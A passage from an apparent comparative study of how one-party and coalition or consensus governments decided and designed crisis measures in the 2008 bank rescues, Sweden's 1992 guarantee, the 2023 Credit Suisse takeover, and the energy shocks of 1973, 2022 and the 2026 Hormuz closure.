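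The classification is also rough. Gunzinger and Sturm treat the United States as unconstrained because President Obama's party held both chambers of Congress in 2009. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and three Republican senators supplied the last of them after insisting on cuts. The resulting stimulus was $787 billion, although two of Obama's main advisers thought filling the gap in demand would take more than $1 trillion.

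Evidence from individual countries partly supports Armingeon. Britain's government announced a cut in value-added tax on 24 November 2008, and shops were charging the lower rate a week later. The three Dutch coalition parties spent much of March 2009 negotiating their stimulus package, which they linked to a later pension age, and reached agreement five weeks after Obama signed his. But in January 2009 Germany's governing coalition, made up of its two largest parties, agreed on a second package worth about 2% of GDP. Schelkle (2009) found that the overall levels of stimulus and monetary easing in the European Union and the United States were surprisingly similar.

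A smaller stimulus may have done little harm in some places. Switzerland promised a stimulus of only 0.5% of GDP and came through the recession well, as Gunzinger and Sturm point out. Countries with generous unemployment insurance also needed fewer new measures, because benefit spending rose automatically as people lost their jobs. Coalitions probably took longer to agree on new spending, but the evidence does not show that this hurt their economies.

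### From Lehman's collapse to a binding decision

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Banks stopped lending to one another, and over the next six weeks governments on both sides of the Atlantic put together rescues. The table shows how many days after the filing each government took its first major binding decision to support its own large banks.

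| Country and government | Decision | Days after Lehman | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Republican president and Democratic Congress | 3 October, up to $700 billion to support banks | 18 | House, Senate and president |
| Netherlands, three-party coalition | 3 October, purchase of Fortis's Dutch business for €16.8 billion | 18 | Leading ministers, and Belgium as the other side of the deal |
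| UK, one-party majority | 8 October, capital and guarantees for large banks | 23 | Prime minister and chancellor |
| Denmark, two-party minority | 10 October, guarantee of deposits and most bank debt | 25 | Parliament |
| Switzerland, four-party council | 16 October, capital for UBS and a fund for its bad assets | 31 | Federal Council, six members of parliament, central bank |
| Norway, three-party majority | 24 October, up to 350 billion kroner in government bills lent to banks | 39 | Parliament |
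| Sweden, four-party majority | 29 October, up to 1,500 billion kronor in guarantees | 44 | Parliament |

The order in the table mostly reflects when trouble arrived. Norwegian and Swedish banks were short of funding but in no immediate danger of failing, whereas Fortis was losing deposits daily. A fairer measure of the decision lag is the time from when a government published its plan to when the legislature passed it. This was 5 days in Denmark, 9 in Sweden, 12 in Norway and 13 in the United States. In the other three countries, ministers acted before parliament dealt with the matter.

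**The United States.** The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, rescued the insurer AIG on 16 September with a loan of up to 85 billion dollars, which did not need a vote in Congress. Four days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend 700 billion dollars on banks' bad assets without court review. The president and the leaders of both parties in both chambers backed a revised version. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected it by 228 votes to 205, and American shares fell by almost 9% that day. The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 October, and the House accepted it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171.

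Five weeks before an election, two thirds of the president's party in the House voted against the first rescue bill. The leaders who could have vetoed the rescue all wanted it, but the bill failed because they couldn't get their members to follow them. This failure of party discipline occurred in a two-party system. European coalition governments were less at risk of this because their members usually vote together.

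The failed vote delayed the law by four days. The bargaining also changed its content, for better and worse. Congress added an inspector general, an oversight panel and limits on executive pay. It also let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument, which allowed the Treasury to decide on 14 October to put capital directly into banks instead of buying bad assets. To win votes, the Senate attached tax breaks worth more than 100 billion dollars, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows, a method also used in Thai coalition politics.

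**Britain.** Gordon Brown's Labour government, which had a Commons majority, published its plan on 8 October, the morning after the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) nearly ran out of cash. It offered banks up to 50 billion pounds of capital, along with guarantees and loans, and five days later committed 37 billion pounds to RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. Euro area leaders adopted a similar approach the weekend after the plan was published, and the United States switched to providing capital within days. The best evidence from this crisis in favour of concentrated power is that a small group of ministers and officials in one country designed a remedy that much of the rich world copied.

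The same government had been much slower a year earlier. Depositors queued outside the mortgage bank Northern Rock in September 2007. Ministers had the votes to nationalise it at any time, but they spent five months looking for a private buyer before they did. In September 2008 they set aside competition rules so that Lloyds TSB could take over HBOS, whose losses soon left the combined bank dependent on the state.

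**The Netherlands.** Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, had bought part of the Dutch bank ABN Amro in 2007 and could not afford it. On 28 September 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put a combined 11.2 billion euros into Fortis. Customers kept withdrawing money, and the deal lasted five days. The Dutch finance minister, Wouter Bos of the Labour Party, and the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende of the Christian Democrats, then bought the Dutch part of Fortis outright. On Sunday 19 October the Dutch government put 10 billion euros into the bank ING.

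Two leaders from rival parties had thus decided as fast as any one-party cabinet. Parliament learned of the Fortis purchase only after it was done. A later parliamentary inquiry criticised Bos for this and found that the ministry had known too little about the condition of the business it was buying. The state had to put in several billion euros more over the next two years. The Dutch coalition held together throughout, but the joint rescue of the bank by three governments broke down.

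The Fortis rescue ended worse in Belgium. The government arranged to sell the Belgian bank to BNP Paribas of France without asking Fortis's shareholders. In December a court froze the sale, and the prime minister resigned over allegations that his office had pressured the judges.

**Switzerland.** The Federal Council used its emergency powers to put 6 billion francs into UBS, while the central bank agreed to take over up to 60 billion dollars of the bank's bad assets. Six members of parliament, three from each chamber, approved the federal money in advance on parliament's behalf, and the full chambers approved it in December. Officials had been preparing a rescue since the spring, so the council could adopt a complete plan even though its finance minister had suffered a cardiac arrest in September and a colleague from another party was standing in.

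**The Nordic countries.** Denmark's minority government agreed its guarantee with the banks on Sunday 5 October, and parliament passed it by that Friday. Norway's scheme let banks exchange mortgage-backed bonds for easily sold government bills. Iceland, whose three big banks were about to fail, passed an emergency law on 6 October within hours of its introduction. All three parliaments took less time than the American Congress.

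### What the rescues cost and demanded

The next table compares the quality of the rescues by the conditions governments set, what taxpayers got back and the depth of the recession. Changes in GDP are rounded to the nearest half point.

| Country | Main conditions | Result for taxpayers | GDP in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 5% dividend, rights to buy shares, limits on executive pay | Profit on bank capital; cost of about $31 billion for the whole programme | −2.5% |
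| UK | 12% return on preference shares, new bosses at RBS and HBOS | Loss of about £10 billion on RBS, small profit on Lloyds | −4.5% |
| Netherlands | At ING, 8.5% return and two directors nominated by the state | Profit of €3.5 billion on ING; years of further support for ABN Amro and Fortis | −3.5% |
| Switzerland | 12.5% interest; UBS bore the first losses on its bad assets | Profit of 1.2 billion francs for the government, and a profit for the central bank | −2% |
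| Denmark | Fees from banks, ban on dividends | Profit on its bank packages overall | −5% |
| Sweden | Fees, limits on executive pay | No guarantee called in | −4.5% |
| Norway | Safe collateral and a market price | Loans repaid | −2% |

The consensus democracies did at least as well as Britain and the United States on cost, partly through luck. RBS had lent far more than any Danish or Norwegian bank, and governments that sold their shares later, when markets had recovered, did better than those that had to sell early. The American terms were generous to the banks at first. A congressional oversight panel calculated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid 254 billion dollars for assets worth about 176 billion. The Treasury still made money on the banks, largely because share prices recovered.

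The depth of a country's recession is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions. Norway took twice as long as the Netherlands to decide but had a milder recession, mainly because of oil. Denmark decided quickly but had a deeper one, because house prices had already begun to fall. Finland's banks needed almost no help, but its output fell by about 8% as exports collapsed. A delay of two or three weeks would have mattered a lot to a particular failing bank, but that effect can't be seen in these figures.

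Ireland shows how expensive a fast decision can be. On the night of 29 September its prime minister and finance minister decided to guarantee about 440 billion euros of six banks' debts, and the rest of the coalition cabinet approved by telephone. Officials believed that the banks were solvent and only short of cash. They were wrong, and the state eventually put about 64 billion euros into the banks, roughly 40% of a year's output. The guarantee covered existing bondholders as well as depositors, so the government gave up its best means of sharing the losses before it knew how large they were. Taking another week to examine the banks' loans might have been better than deciding overnight.

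### Sweden's rescue of 1992

The Nordic decisions of 2008 had a precedent in Sweden in 1992, when agreement was much harder to reach. Swedish banks had lent heavily on property in the late 1980s, and prices then collapsed. Carl Bildt's government was a minority coalition of four centre-right parties. On 9 September 1992 the parent company of Gota Bank, one of the larger lenders, went bankrupt. On 24 September, with the support of the Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, the government announced that the state would guarantee all the banks' debts. During those fifteen days, the central bank was also defending the currency with an overnight interest rate of 500%.

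The cross-party agreement made the guarantee believable to foreign lenders. An election was due in 1994, and a guarantee from the government alone would have lasted only as long as the government did. The Social Democrats, the party most likely to replace Bildt, had already accepted the guarantee, and they kept it when they returned to office that year. A majoritarian government can act on its own, but it cannot give lenders the same assurance without the opposition's agreement.

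The guarantee protected depositors and lenders but excluded shareholders. Banks that wanted capital had to disclose their losses to a new authority and show that they could survive. The state took full ownership of Nordbanken and Gota Bank and moved their bad loans into separate companies, which sold them off over several years. The rescue initially cost about 4% of GDP. By later estimates, the state recovered at least half of that, and perhaps nearly all, by selling assets and shares.

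Sweden was quick only in deciding what to do. Finance companies began to fail in the autumn of 1990, and Nordbanken needed state capital in 1991, but for a year or more governments of both the left and the right treated each failure as a separate problem. Parliament passed the law behind the guarantee on 18 December, almost three months after ministers announced it, but lenders had accepted the announcement without waiting for the law. Output fell three years in a row. As in Britain in early 2020, most of the delay came before any agreement was needed, while the authorities still thought the trouble was limited.

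Fear of lock-in seems to have mattered little here. The guarantee was explicitly temporary, and parliament ended it in 1996. No party wanted the state to own most of the banking system permanently.

### The Credit Suisse weekend

Fifteen years after rescuing UBS, Switzerland had to rescue its other big bank, Credit Suisse. On 15 March 2023 Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the share price fell by as much as 30%. By the end of the week customers were withdrawing more than 10 billion francs a day. On Sunday 19 March the Federal Council announced that UBS would buy the bank for 3 billion francs. It had used its emergency powers to cancel the shareholders' right to vote on the takeover, to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and to guarantee 100 billion francs of central bank loans. The small parliamentary delegation that had approved the 2008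 rescue also approved the 109 billion francs.

Four days is fast, but it was about the normal pace that month. The weekend before, American regulators and the Treasury had guaranteed all deposits at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and the British authorities had sold its British arm to HSBC for one pound. All three systems legally allowed a few officials and ministers to act before Monday.

Parliament refused its consent at a special session in April. The upper house approved the guarantees, but the lower house rejected them twice, with the Social Democrats and Greens on the left and the Swiss People's Party on the right voting against. The refusal had no legal effect, because the delegation's approval had already bound the state, but it was a clear protest about public consent. The left objected mostly to the lack of conditions on the bank, while the right objected to using public money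 at all, so no version of the rescue could have satisfied both. Under an ordinary procedure, that disagreement could have delayed the rescue past Monday.

The rescue cost taxpayers nothing. UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023 after paying the government about 200 million francs in fees. But the rescue left Switzerland with one bank whose balance sheet is about twice the size of the country's economy, and a court has found the write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds unlawful.

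A parliamentary committee of inquiry, the fifth in Switzerland's history, reported in December 2024. It blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the bank's failure and credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. It also criticised the financial regulator for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017, and found that ministers and parliament had hesitated to strengthen the rules for banks too big to fail. Many other financial centres already had a law allowing the state to guarantee emergency central bank loans. The Federal Council had announced such a law in March 2022, but no bill was ready a year later, so the council had to create the guarantee by ordinance over the weekend.

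The inquiry's findings suggest that the emergency clause partly made up for a lack of preparation, but may also have made that lack easier to tolerate. Ministers who know they can legislate in a weekend have less reason to spend political effort on a law for a crisis that may never come. In 2008, officials had spent months working out the UBS plan, and the state made a profit. In 2023, they had prepared several scenarios, including a plan to wind up the bank under the rules written after 2008, but the council judged that plan too dangerous and chose a takeover whose terms it had to settle in days.

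Banking reform after 2008 gives little support to Andersson and Lindvall's argument that power-sharing countries are readier to invest in the future. The United States passed its main reform in July 2010, Switzerland in September 2011 and Britain in December 2013. The Swiss regulator then loosened the requirements for Credit Suisse without a vote in parliament, so the broad agreement behind the reform didn't keep them in place.

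### Capital rules still in dispute in 2026

The main reform since the takeover concerns UBS's foreign subsidiaries. If these lose value, the Swiss parent bank's capital shrinks. Credit Suisse could not easily sell foreign businesses in its last months, because selling at a low price would have exposed a loss that the parent lacked the capital to absorb. The Federal Council therefore proposed in June 2025 that UBS back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first.

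Rival proposals in parliament ranged from 50% to 100% (Blunschi, *UBS-Showdown im Ständerat*, 2026). At the start of September 2026, a parliamentary committee backed a softer version that would let UBS meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, the type the regulator wiped out in 2023 (Swissinfo, *UBS scores interim win on capital buffer rules*, 2026). On 23 September, the upper house rejected that version and voted 29 to 16 to require 90% in common equity (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026).

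UBS estimates that the 90% rule would require it to hold about 16 billion dollars more in capital (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). According to Foy's *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* (2026), the bank's options range from retaining billions in extra capital to shrinking its business abroad. On 24 November the lower house's economic committee also backed the rule, by a narrow majority (Bilanz, *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer*, 2026). That afternoon the bankers' association urged the full lower house to reject it (*Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council*, 2026).

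By then more than three and a half years had passed since the four-day rescue. Part of the delay came from the government waiting for the inquiry's findings before it proposed a law, and the council published its main proposal more than two years after the rescue. The two chambers account for much less of the delay. Less consensual systems have not finished reforming their bank rules either. American regulators proposed much higher capital requirements for large banks in July 2023, and after heavy lobbying announced in September 2024 that they would roughly halve the increase.

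Whether parliament's bargaining has improved the Swiss rule depends on how much capital one thinks a bank the size of UBS needs. The upper house weakened the government's proposal only slightly and rejected the version UBS preferred. This fits Keefer's finding that lobbyists have a harder time when more people must agree. But bargaining takes time, and the new rule may not yet apply when UBS next gets into trouble. The Federal Council could again decide in a weekend, but no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS.

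## Energy shocks of 1973, 2022 and 2026

An energy shock usually moves more slowly than a bank run, because the fuel already in tanks and ships lasts for weeks. Governments want to shield people from high prices, but they need people to use less fuel, which high prices encourage. They can cut fuel taxes within days because they don't have to decide who qualifies, but the cuts are expensive and weaken the incentive to save fuel. Payments to poor households cost less and leave fuel prices unchanged, but they arrive quickly only if the state already knows who those households are.

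For each shock, the comparison below covers the start date, the first binding measure, the cost, how well governments targeted their aid, and whether energy use fell. It follows the OECD (2026) in counting aid as targeted unless its main beneficiaries are all households, all firms or all energy users.

### Car-free Sundays and the three-day week

On 17 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers began to cut their output. Within days they stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel. By January the official price of oil was about four times its prewar level.

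| | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Five-party coalition | One-party majority |
| First binding limit on energy use | 4 November, ban on Sunday driving (18 days) | 13 November, state of emergency with limits on electricity use (27 days) |
| Strictest measure | Petrol rationing, 12 January to 4 February | Three-day working week, 1 January to 7 March |
| Who bore the cost | Mostly drivers | Firms and workers that relied on mains electricity |
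| Oil use in 1974 | Fell | Fell |

Joop den Uyl's Dutch cabinet took 163 days to form after the election of November 1972, but once in office it acted before the British government did. In January 1974 parliament passed an enabling act that let ministers regulate wages, other incomes and dismissals during that year without a new statute each time. The five coalition parties agreed to this even though they had strong and differing views on the subject, which was more divisive than a driving ban.

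The Dutch response was fast, but it may have been stricter than necessary. The historians Duco Hellema, Cees Wiebes and Toby Witte found that the embargo did little damage, because the oil companies sent Arab oil elsewhere and supplied Rotterdam from other countries. Ministers could not be sure of this in November. The driving ban at least cost little, and many people enjoyed cycling on the empty motorways.

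Britain also faced a coal shortage. Its miners began an overtime ban on 12 November in support of a pay claim, and coal produced most of the country's electricity. Edward Heath's Conservative government declared a state of emergency the next day. On 13 December Heath announced that from the new year most businesses could use electricity on only three days a week. The miners then voted for a full strike, and Heath called an election for 28 February. He lost his majority, and the Labour minority government that replaced his settled with the miners within days.

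Heath had a parliamentary majority and emergency powers, so he could ration electricity quickly, but he could not make miners dig coal. Their union was outside the government but still had an effective veto. The dispute resembled Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition model, and having a one-party cabinet did not prevent it. We cannot know whether a coalition that included the miners' allies would have settled sooner, or on what terms.

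Dutch output grew in 1974 while Britain's fell, but the Netherlands also had a huge gas field at Groningen and no coal strike. The fall in oil use is weak evidence that either government's measures worked, since the price of oil had quadrupled.

Other power-sharing countries took longer than the Dutch, who were under embargo. Switzerland and Denmark first banned Sunday driving on 25 November. The United States was also under embargo, and its divided government took until 27 November, 41 days after the cuts began, to pass a law for allocating oil among regions and controlling its price. The controls kept the price of much American oil below the world level, and by February drivers were queueing for petrol.

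### Power companies in September 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after gas prices had already risen steeply over the winter. Over the following months it reduced gas deliveries to Europe. On the evening of Friday 2 September, the Russian company Gazprom announced that its main pipeline to Germany would stay shut, which threatened power companies within days.

Power companies often sell electricity months in advance, and they must deposit cash with a clearing house in case they fail to deliver. If a company has sold a million megawatt-hours at 100 euros each and the market price rises to 400, it has to deposit about 300 million euros. It gets the money back when it delivers the power, but it can run out of cash before then. Governments feared that one default would cause others across the market, as Lehman's had among banks.

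| Country and government | Announcement | Days after 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, one-party minority | 3 September, guarantees of up to 250 billion kronor | 1 |
| Finland, five-party coalition | 4 September, loans and guarantees of up to €10 billion | 2 |
| Switzerland, four-party council | 6 September, credit line of 4 billion francs for Axpo | 4 |
| UK, one-party majority | 8 September, financing scheme of up to £40 billion | 6 |

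The Swedish parliament approved its guarantees on Monday 5 September, six days before a general election. Finland's five parties agreed over the weekend, and on Tuesday the state lent 2.35 billion euros to Fortum, the largest Finnish power company. Britain's scheme opened for applications only on 17 October. These dates show that the power-sharing countries could decide in days, but the order in the table doesn't prove that they were better at deciding. British companies may have been under less immediate pressure, and Liz Truss had become prime minister only two days before the scheme was announced.

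In May 2022 the Swiss Federal Council sent parliament a bill for rescuing large electricity companies. The chambers were still debating it in September, so the council used its emergency clause to give a credit line to Axpo, the country's largest electricity producer, which several cantons own. Parliament adopted the act on 30 September, more than four months after receiving the bill. Axpo never drew on the credit line.

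### Household bills in 2022

Rising bills gave governments more time, and here the differences between them were larger.

| | Britain | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | One-party majority | Four-party coalition | Two-party minority |
| First relief after the invasion | Fuel duty cut, 23 March (27 days) | Fuel duty cut, 1 April (36 days) | Electricity subsidy already in force |
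| Main price measure announced | 8 September | 20 September | December 2021 |
| Main measure took effect | 1 October | 1 January 2023 | On bills for December 2021 |
| Expected cost at launch | £60 billion for six months, almost half of it for businesses | €23.5 billion for 2023 | Later tens of billions of kroner |
| Who benefited | All households, with no limit on use | All small users, up to 1,200 m³ of gas and 2,900 kWh of electricity a year | All households, up to 5,000 kWh a month |
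| Energy use in 2022 | Gas use fell by less than a tenth | Gas use fell by about 22% | Household electricity use fell |

Truss announced the British guarantee on her third day in office. It limited the unit prices of gas and electricity so that a typical household would pay about 2,500 pounds a year, instead of the 3,549 pounds the regulator had announced in August. The guarantee had to wait while the governing party spent the summer choosing a leader, because Boris Johnson, who announced his resignation on 7 July, left large spending decisions to his successor. No coalition partner or second chamber delayed it.

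The Dutch cabinet announced its cap twelve days after Britain, but the cap took effect three months after Britain's because energy suppliers needed time to change their billing. In the meantime, the government paid households 190 euros in November and again in December. Almost all of the Dutch delay therefore came after the announcement, and bargaining between parties was not its main cause.

The slower Dutch measure was also better designed. Customers paid the market price above the Dutch limit, and the OECD notes that the thresholds differed between warm and cold months, which gave customers a reason to save energy all year. Britain subsidised every unit, so a large house with a heated pool received more help than a small flat. Neither government varied its price measure by income, although in May Britain had also announced 650 pounds for households on means-tested benefits, and the Dutch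 had a separate allowance for people on low incomes.

Both plans were first expected to cost about 2.4% of annual GDP, and both cost far less because wholesale prices fell. In October, after Truss's unfunded tax cuts had caused turmoil in the bond market, Britain's new finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, shortened the guarantee from two years to six months. One-party government made it equally easy to commit the money and to withdraw the commitment, as it had with the poll tax.

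The difference in gas use is weak evidence about the two designs. The Dutch cap did not start until 2023, so it cannot explain a fall in 2022. Dutch industry cut its use sharply when gas became expensive, while Britain burned extra gas to generate electricity for export to France, whose nuclear plants were producing less than usual.

Norway's parliament approved its electricity subsidy in the same month the government proposed it, more than two months before the invasion. The state at first paid 55% of the price above 70 øre per kilowatt-hour, and later raised the share to 90%. Norway could afford this because the state earns more when gas and electricity are expensive. Sweden's new coalition government had campaigned on help with electricity bills by 1 November 2022, but the first payments reached households in the south only in February 2023, after officials worked out which agency could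 make them.

On 1 March, five days after the invasion, the United States joined other countries in releasing emergency oil stocks, and on 31 March President Biden ordered the release of a further 180 million barrels over six months. The Inflation Reduction Act, which offered about 370 billion dollars for clean energy and climate programmes over ten years, became law only on 16 August. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 after more than a year of bargaining among Democrats. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early. Andersson and Lindvall would expect this of long-term investment where hostile parties alternate in power, though a single law is weak support for their theory.

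Across 41 countries, announced support came to about 400 billion dollars in 2022 and 405 billion in 2023, according to the OECD, and nearly 80% of the cost went on untargeted measures. Many "temporary" measures lasted longer than planned. Britain's fuel duty cut of March 2022 was supposed to end after a year but was still in force in early 2026, and successive Dutch cabinets extended theirs too. The lock-in that Andersson and Lindvall describe, in which a coalition partner blocks repeal, does not explain the British case, because no coalition partner could block repeal there. British ministers feared the reaction of drivers, who would notice the increase. A sunset clause does little when the government itself keeps renewing the measure.

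### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and on 4 March declared the strait closed. About 20 million barrels of oil and oil products had passed through it each day in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait had fallen to less than a tenth of their previous volume, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA 2026), which coordinates emergency oil stocks among mostly rich democracies.

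The 2026 shock hit oil first, whereas the 2022 shock began with Russian gas. Elisabetta Cornago and John Springford explain in the Centre for European Reform's *Energy shock 2.0* that oil prices react quickly because traders can store oil and sell it later. By mid-April, oil prices had risen about as much as at the height of the 2022 shock, while gas and electricity prices had risen less, partly because Europe now bought gas from more suppliers.

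Ceasefires in April and June did not reopen the strait for long. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in mid-November ship traffic was still about 65% below its pre-war level, although Gulf oil exports had recovered to 26% below theirs. European diesel cost nearly 180 dollars a barrel, 77% more than before the war. Governments had first treated the disruption as a matter of weeks, but by then it had lasted almost nine months.

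### Thirty-two governments agree in eleven days

On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the war began, the 32 members of the IEA unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves. This was more than twice the 183 million barrels released in 2022 (Bloomberg, *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves*, 2026). Any member could have refused, so the agency had more potential veto players than any national government in this comparison, but its members met on 10 March and agreed the next day.

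They could do so because they had settled most of the difficult questions long before. Industrial countries founded the agency in 1974 in response to the Arab embargo, and its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Governments and companies had therefore already paid for the oil. The members held over 1.2 billion barrels of emergency stocks, plus 600 million that governments required companies to hold. They had also carried out five joint releases, in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022, so they already had a procedure.

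The founding treaty also has a stronger rule for severe shortages, under which emergency measures start unless a special majority votes to stop them. Members have never used that rule and have always preferred to agree on a voluntary release.

Agreement was also cheap because each government chose how and when to contribute. The IEA (2026) listed the first pledges, which came to 426 million barrels:

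| Country | Pledge in million barrels |
|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 |
| Netherlands | 5.4 |
| Sweden | 2.1 |
| Finland | 1.8 |
| Denmark | 1.2 |
| Norway | 0.4 |
| Switzerland | Not on the list |

Some countries sold public stocks, while others let companies hold smaller stocks than the law normally required. Canada counted 23.6 million barrels of extra production toward its contribution. Switzerland could vote for the release without being listed as a contributor.

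The members also wanted much the same thing. Most were absorbed, in Tsebelis's terms, because they would accept whatever the others accepted. The American energy secretary described the release as a response to a request from President Trump (Fuel Oil News, *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict*, 2026). Japan had said it would release its own stocks regardless (Bloomberg, *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles*, 2026). A government that held out therefore could not have prevented most of the release and would have gained little by trying.

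Delivery took much longer than the decision. Asian and Pacific members made their oil available at once, but stocks in Europe and the Americas became available only from the end of March, according to the IEA (2026). The United States expected to need about 120 days to deliver its share. By 7 October members had released about 325 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). That is about 1.5 million barrels a day since March, less than a tenth of what the strait had carried. Reuters' *32 nations agree to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026) attributes the rise in oil prices on the day of the announcement to fears of a long disruption. The release may still have kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been.

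The agreement came under more strain in autumn, when diesel prices reached records in many markets. Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other countries released more of their reserves, and on 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels. Five days later the IEA's members agreed to speed up their releases and put diesel first. Abnett and Hansen (2026), in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, report that analysts and some governments doubted that this was new oil. By the end of October EU countries had pledged 20.5 million barrels of diesel, according to Euronews' *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow* (2026). In November the IEA's members planned to make another 71 million barrels available by the end of February.

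Oil stocks make agreement easy only while countries still have oil to release. Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that the American reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982. G7 members also promised not to restrict energy exports to one another, a commitment that Trump's threat had put in doubt.

Governments found it much harder to agree on using less oil. A stock release uses oil that taxpayers or drivers have already paid for, whereas a driving ban imposes a new burden on voters. Moscovici and Nguyen (2026), in *War in Iran*, tracked all 27 EU countries until 9 April and found none with meaningful measures to reduce oil demand, although the IEA and the European Commission had asked for them. Denmark and Luxembourg did encourage savings at home, though. In July 2022, by contrast, EU ministers took only six days to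 accept a proposal for a voluntary 15% cut in gas use, which fell by almost 18% over the following winter. By late October 2026, EU ministers were preparing to consider cuts in demand if the strait stayed closed, according to Euronews' *Europe weighs energy-saving measures as Middle East crisis deepens* (2026).

### Who received aid in 2026

Most governments turned to tax cuts again. By 9 April, 26 OECD countries had introduced at least one support measure. According to the OECD, about a third of the measures were targeted and about two thirds were temporary. Moscovici and Nguyen found that 22 EU countries had acted, of which 21 gave priority to broad support and only 11 gave any targeted help. European governments had committed 11.8 billion euros by 16 June, over 54% of it untargeted, according to the *2026 European energy crisis fiscal response tracker* (2026) from Bruegel, a Brussels research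 institute. Bruegel also calculates that 86% of the money made it more attractive to burn fossil fuels.

The next table applies the OECD's definition of targeting to the measures listed for four countries. The budgets come from Bruegel, and the shares and amounts per resident are calculated from them.

| | Britain | Netherlands | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | One-party majority | Coalition | Minority coalition | One-party minority |
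| Main aid | Payments to low-income households that heat with oil, from March | Emergency fund for bills, home improvements, tax cuts | Fuel duty cut from May to September; payments for past gas and electricity use | No road-use tax on petrol and diesel from April to September |
| Budget | €61 million | About €970 million | About €430 million | No total given |
| Budget per resident | Under €1 | About €54 | About €40 | |
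| Share open to everyone | None | 35% to 62% | About 87% | Nearly all |

The Dutch range depends on how one classifies a home-improvement fund and an unexplained remainder, and it treats all the tax cuts as open to everyone. Even so, the two consensus democracies with budgets in the table differed widely in their spending. Sweden spent mostly on broad aid, while much of the Dutch package went to particular groups or to insulation, which reduces energy use.

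Britain's aid was perfectly targeted but tiny, and it covered only one group. Most drivers and households had to pay the higher prices with no help except the old fuel duty cut, which the trackers do not count as a response to the new shock. A government can therefore score perfectly on targeting without protecting everyone who needed help.

Countries outside this group show no pattern by type of democracy either. France, which has strongly majoritarian elections, joined Britain in choosing targeted subsidies, while majoritarian Australia cut fuel taxes (Gabbatiss 2026, *Iran war analysis*). Spain, which has proportional elections and a coalition government, accounted for almost half of Bruegel's total, with more than half of its own spending going to lower VAT. New Zealand, also governed by a coalition, raised a tax credit for working families by NZ$50 a week. Nearly all EU countries share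 power in some way, so we can't tell from their common preference for broad support whether one-party governments would have done better.

The New Zealand measure was to run until March 2027, but would stop earlier if petrol stayed below 3 New Zealand dollars a litre for four weeks. Sweden and Norway instead set their fuel tax cuts to end in September, and diesel prices peaked in October. Tying the end of a measure to the price relies less on guessing how long the crisis will last.

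Sweden's payments for electricity and gas compensated people for energy used in January and February. The war began on the last day of that period, so the payments were relief for earlier bills. Households that had used the most energy received the most, but nobody could increase a payment by using more afterwards, so people still had a reason to save. The social insurance system paid the money automatically, which the Swedish authorities had struggled to arrange in the winter of 2022.

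Sweden's fuel tax cut also covered the months up to its September election. Moscovici and Nguyen found no clear link across the EU between election dates and the scale of support, so the cut may not have been an attempt to buy votes. A simpler explanation is that broad measures are easy to administer and agree on. The OECD's economic outlook (2026) adds that they spare politicians difficult decisions about who qualifies. This matters in any cabinet, but perhaps most in one whose parties represent different voters.

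### Limits of the comparison

The trackers record what governments announced, and several differences between countries, including their exposure to the shock, could explain those announcements better than their constitutions do. About 90% of the oil and gas that passed through the strait went to Asia, where at least 16 countries had taken drastic steps to save fuel by early April. The EU bought only about 11% of its oil and 4% of its liquefied gas directly from the Middle East, although it paid the higher world price for the rest. Norway exports oil and gas, so the shock enriched the state but hurt drivers. Most British and Dutch homes use gas for heating, while few Swedish and Finnish homes do.

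Fiscal room also differed. Average public debt in OECD countries had risen from 73% of GDP in 2007 to 113%, but Sweden's was about a third of GDP and Britain's was close to 100%. Britain may have chosen narrow aid in 2026 because it could not easily afford another general guarantee. In 2022, under the same electoral system, its one-party government had chosen a very broad guarantee.

Some countries also had less reason to announce new measures because they already had policies in place. The British and Dutch fuel duty cuts of 2022 were still in force, and since October 2025 Norwegian households had been able to choose a state-subsidised fixed electricity price. Bruegel's European total leaves out a 5-billion-euro Italian package because Italy approved it ten days before the war. Including it would have raised the total by more than 40%.

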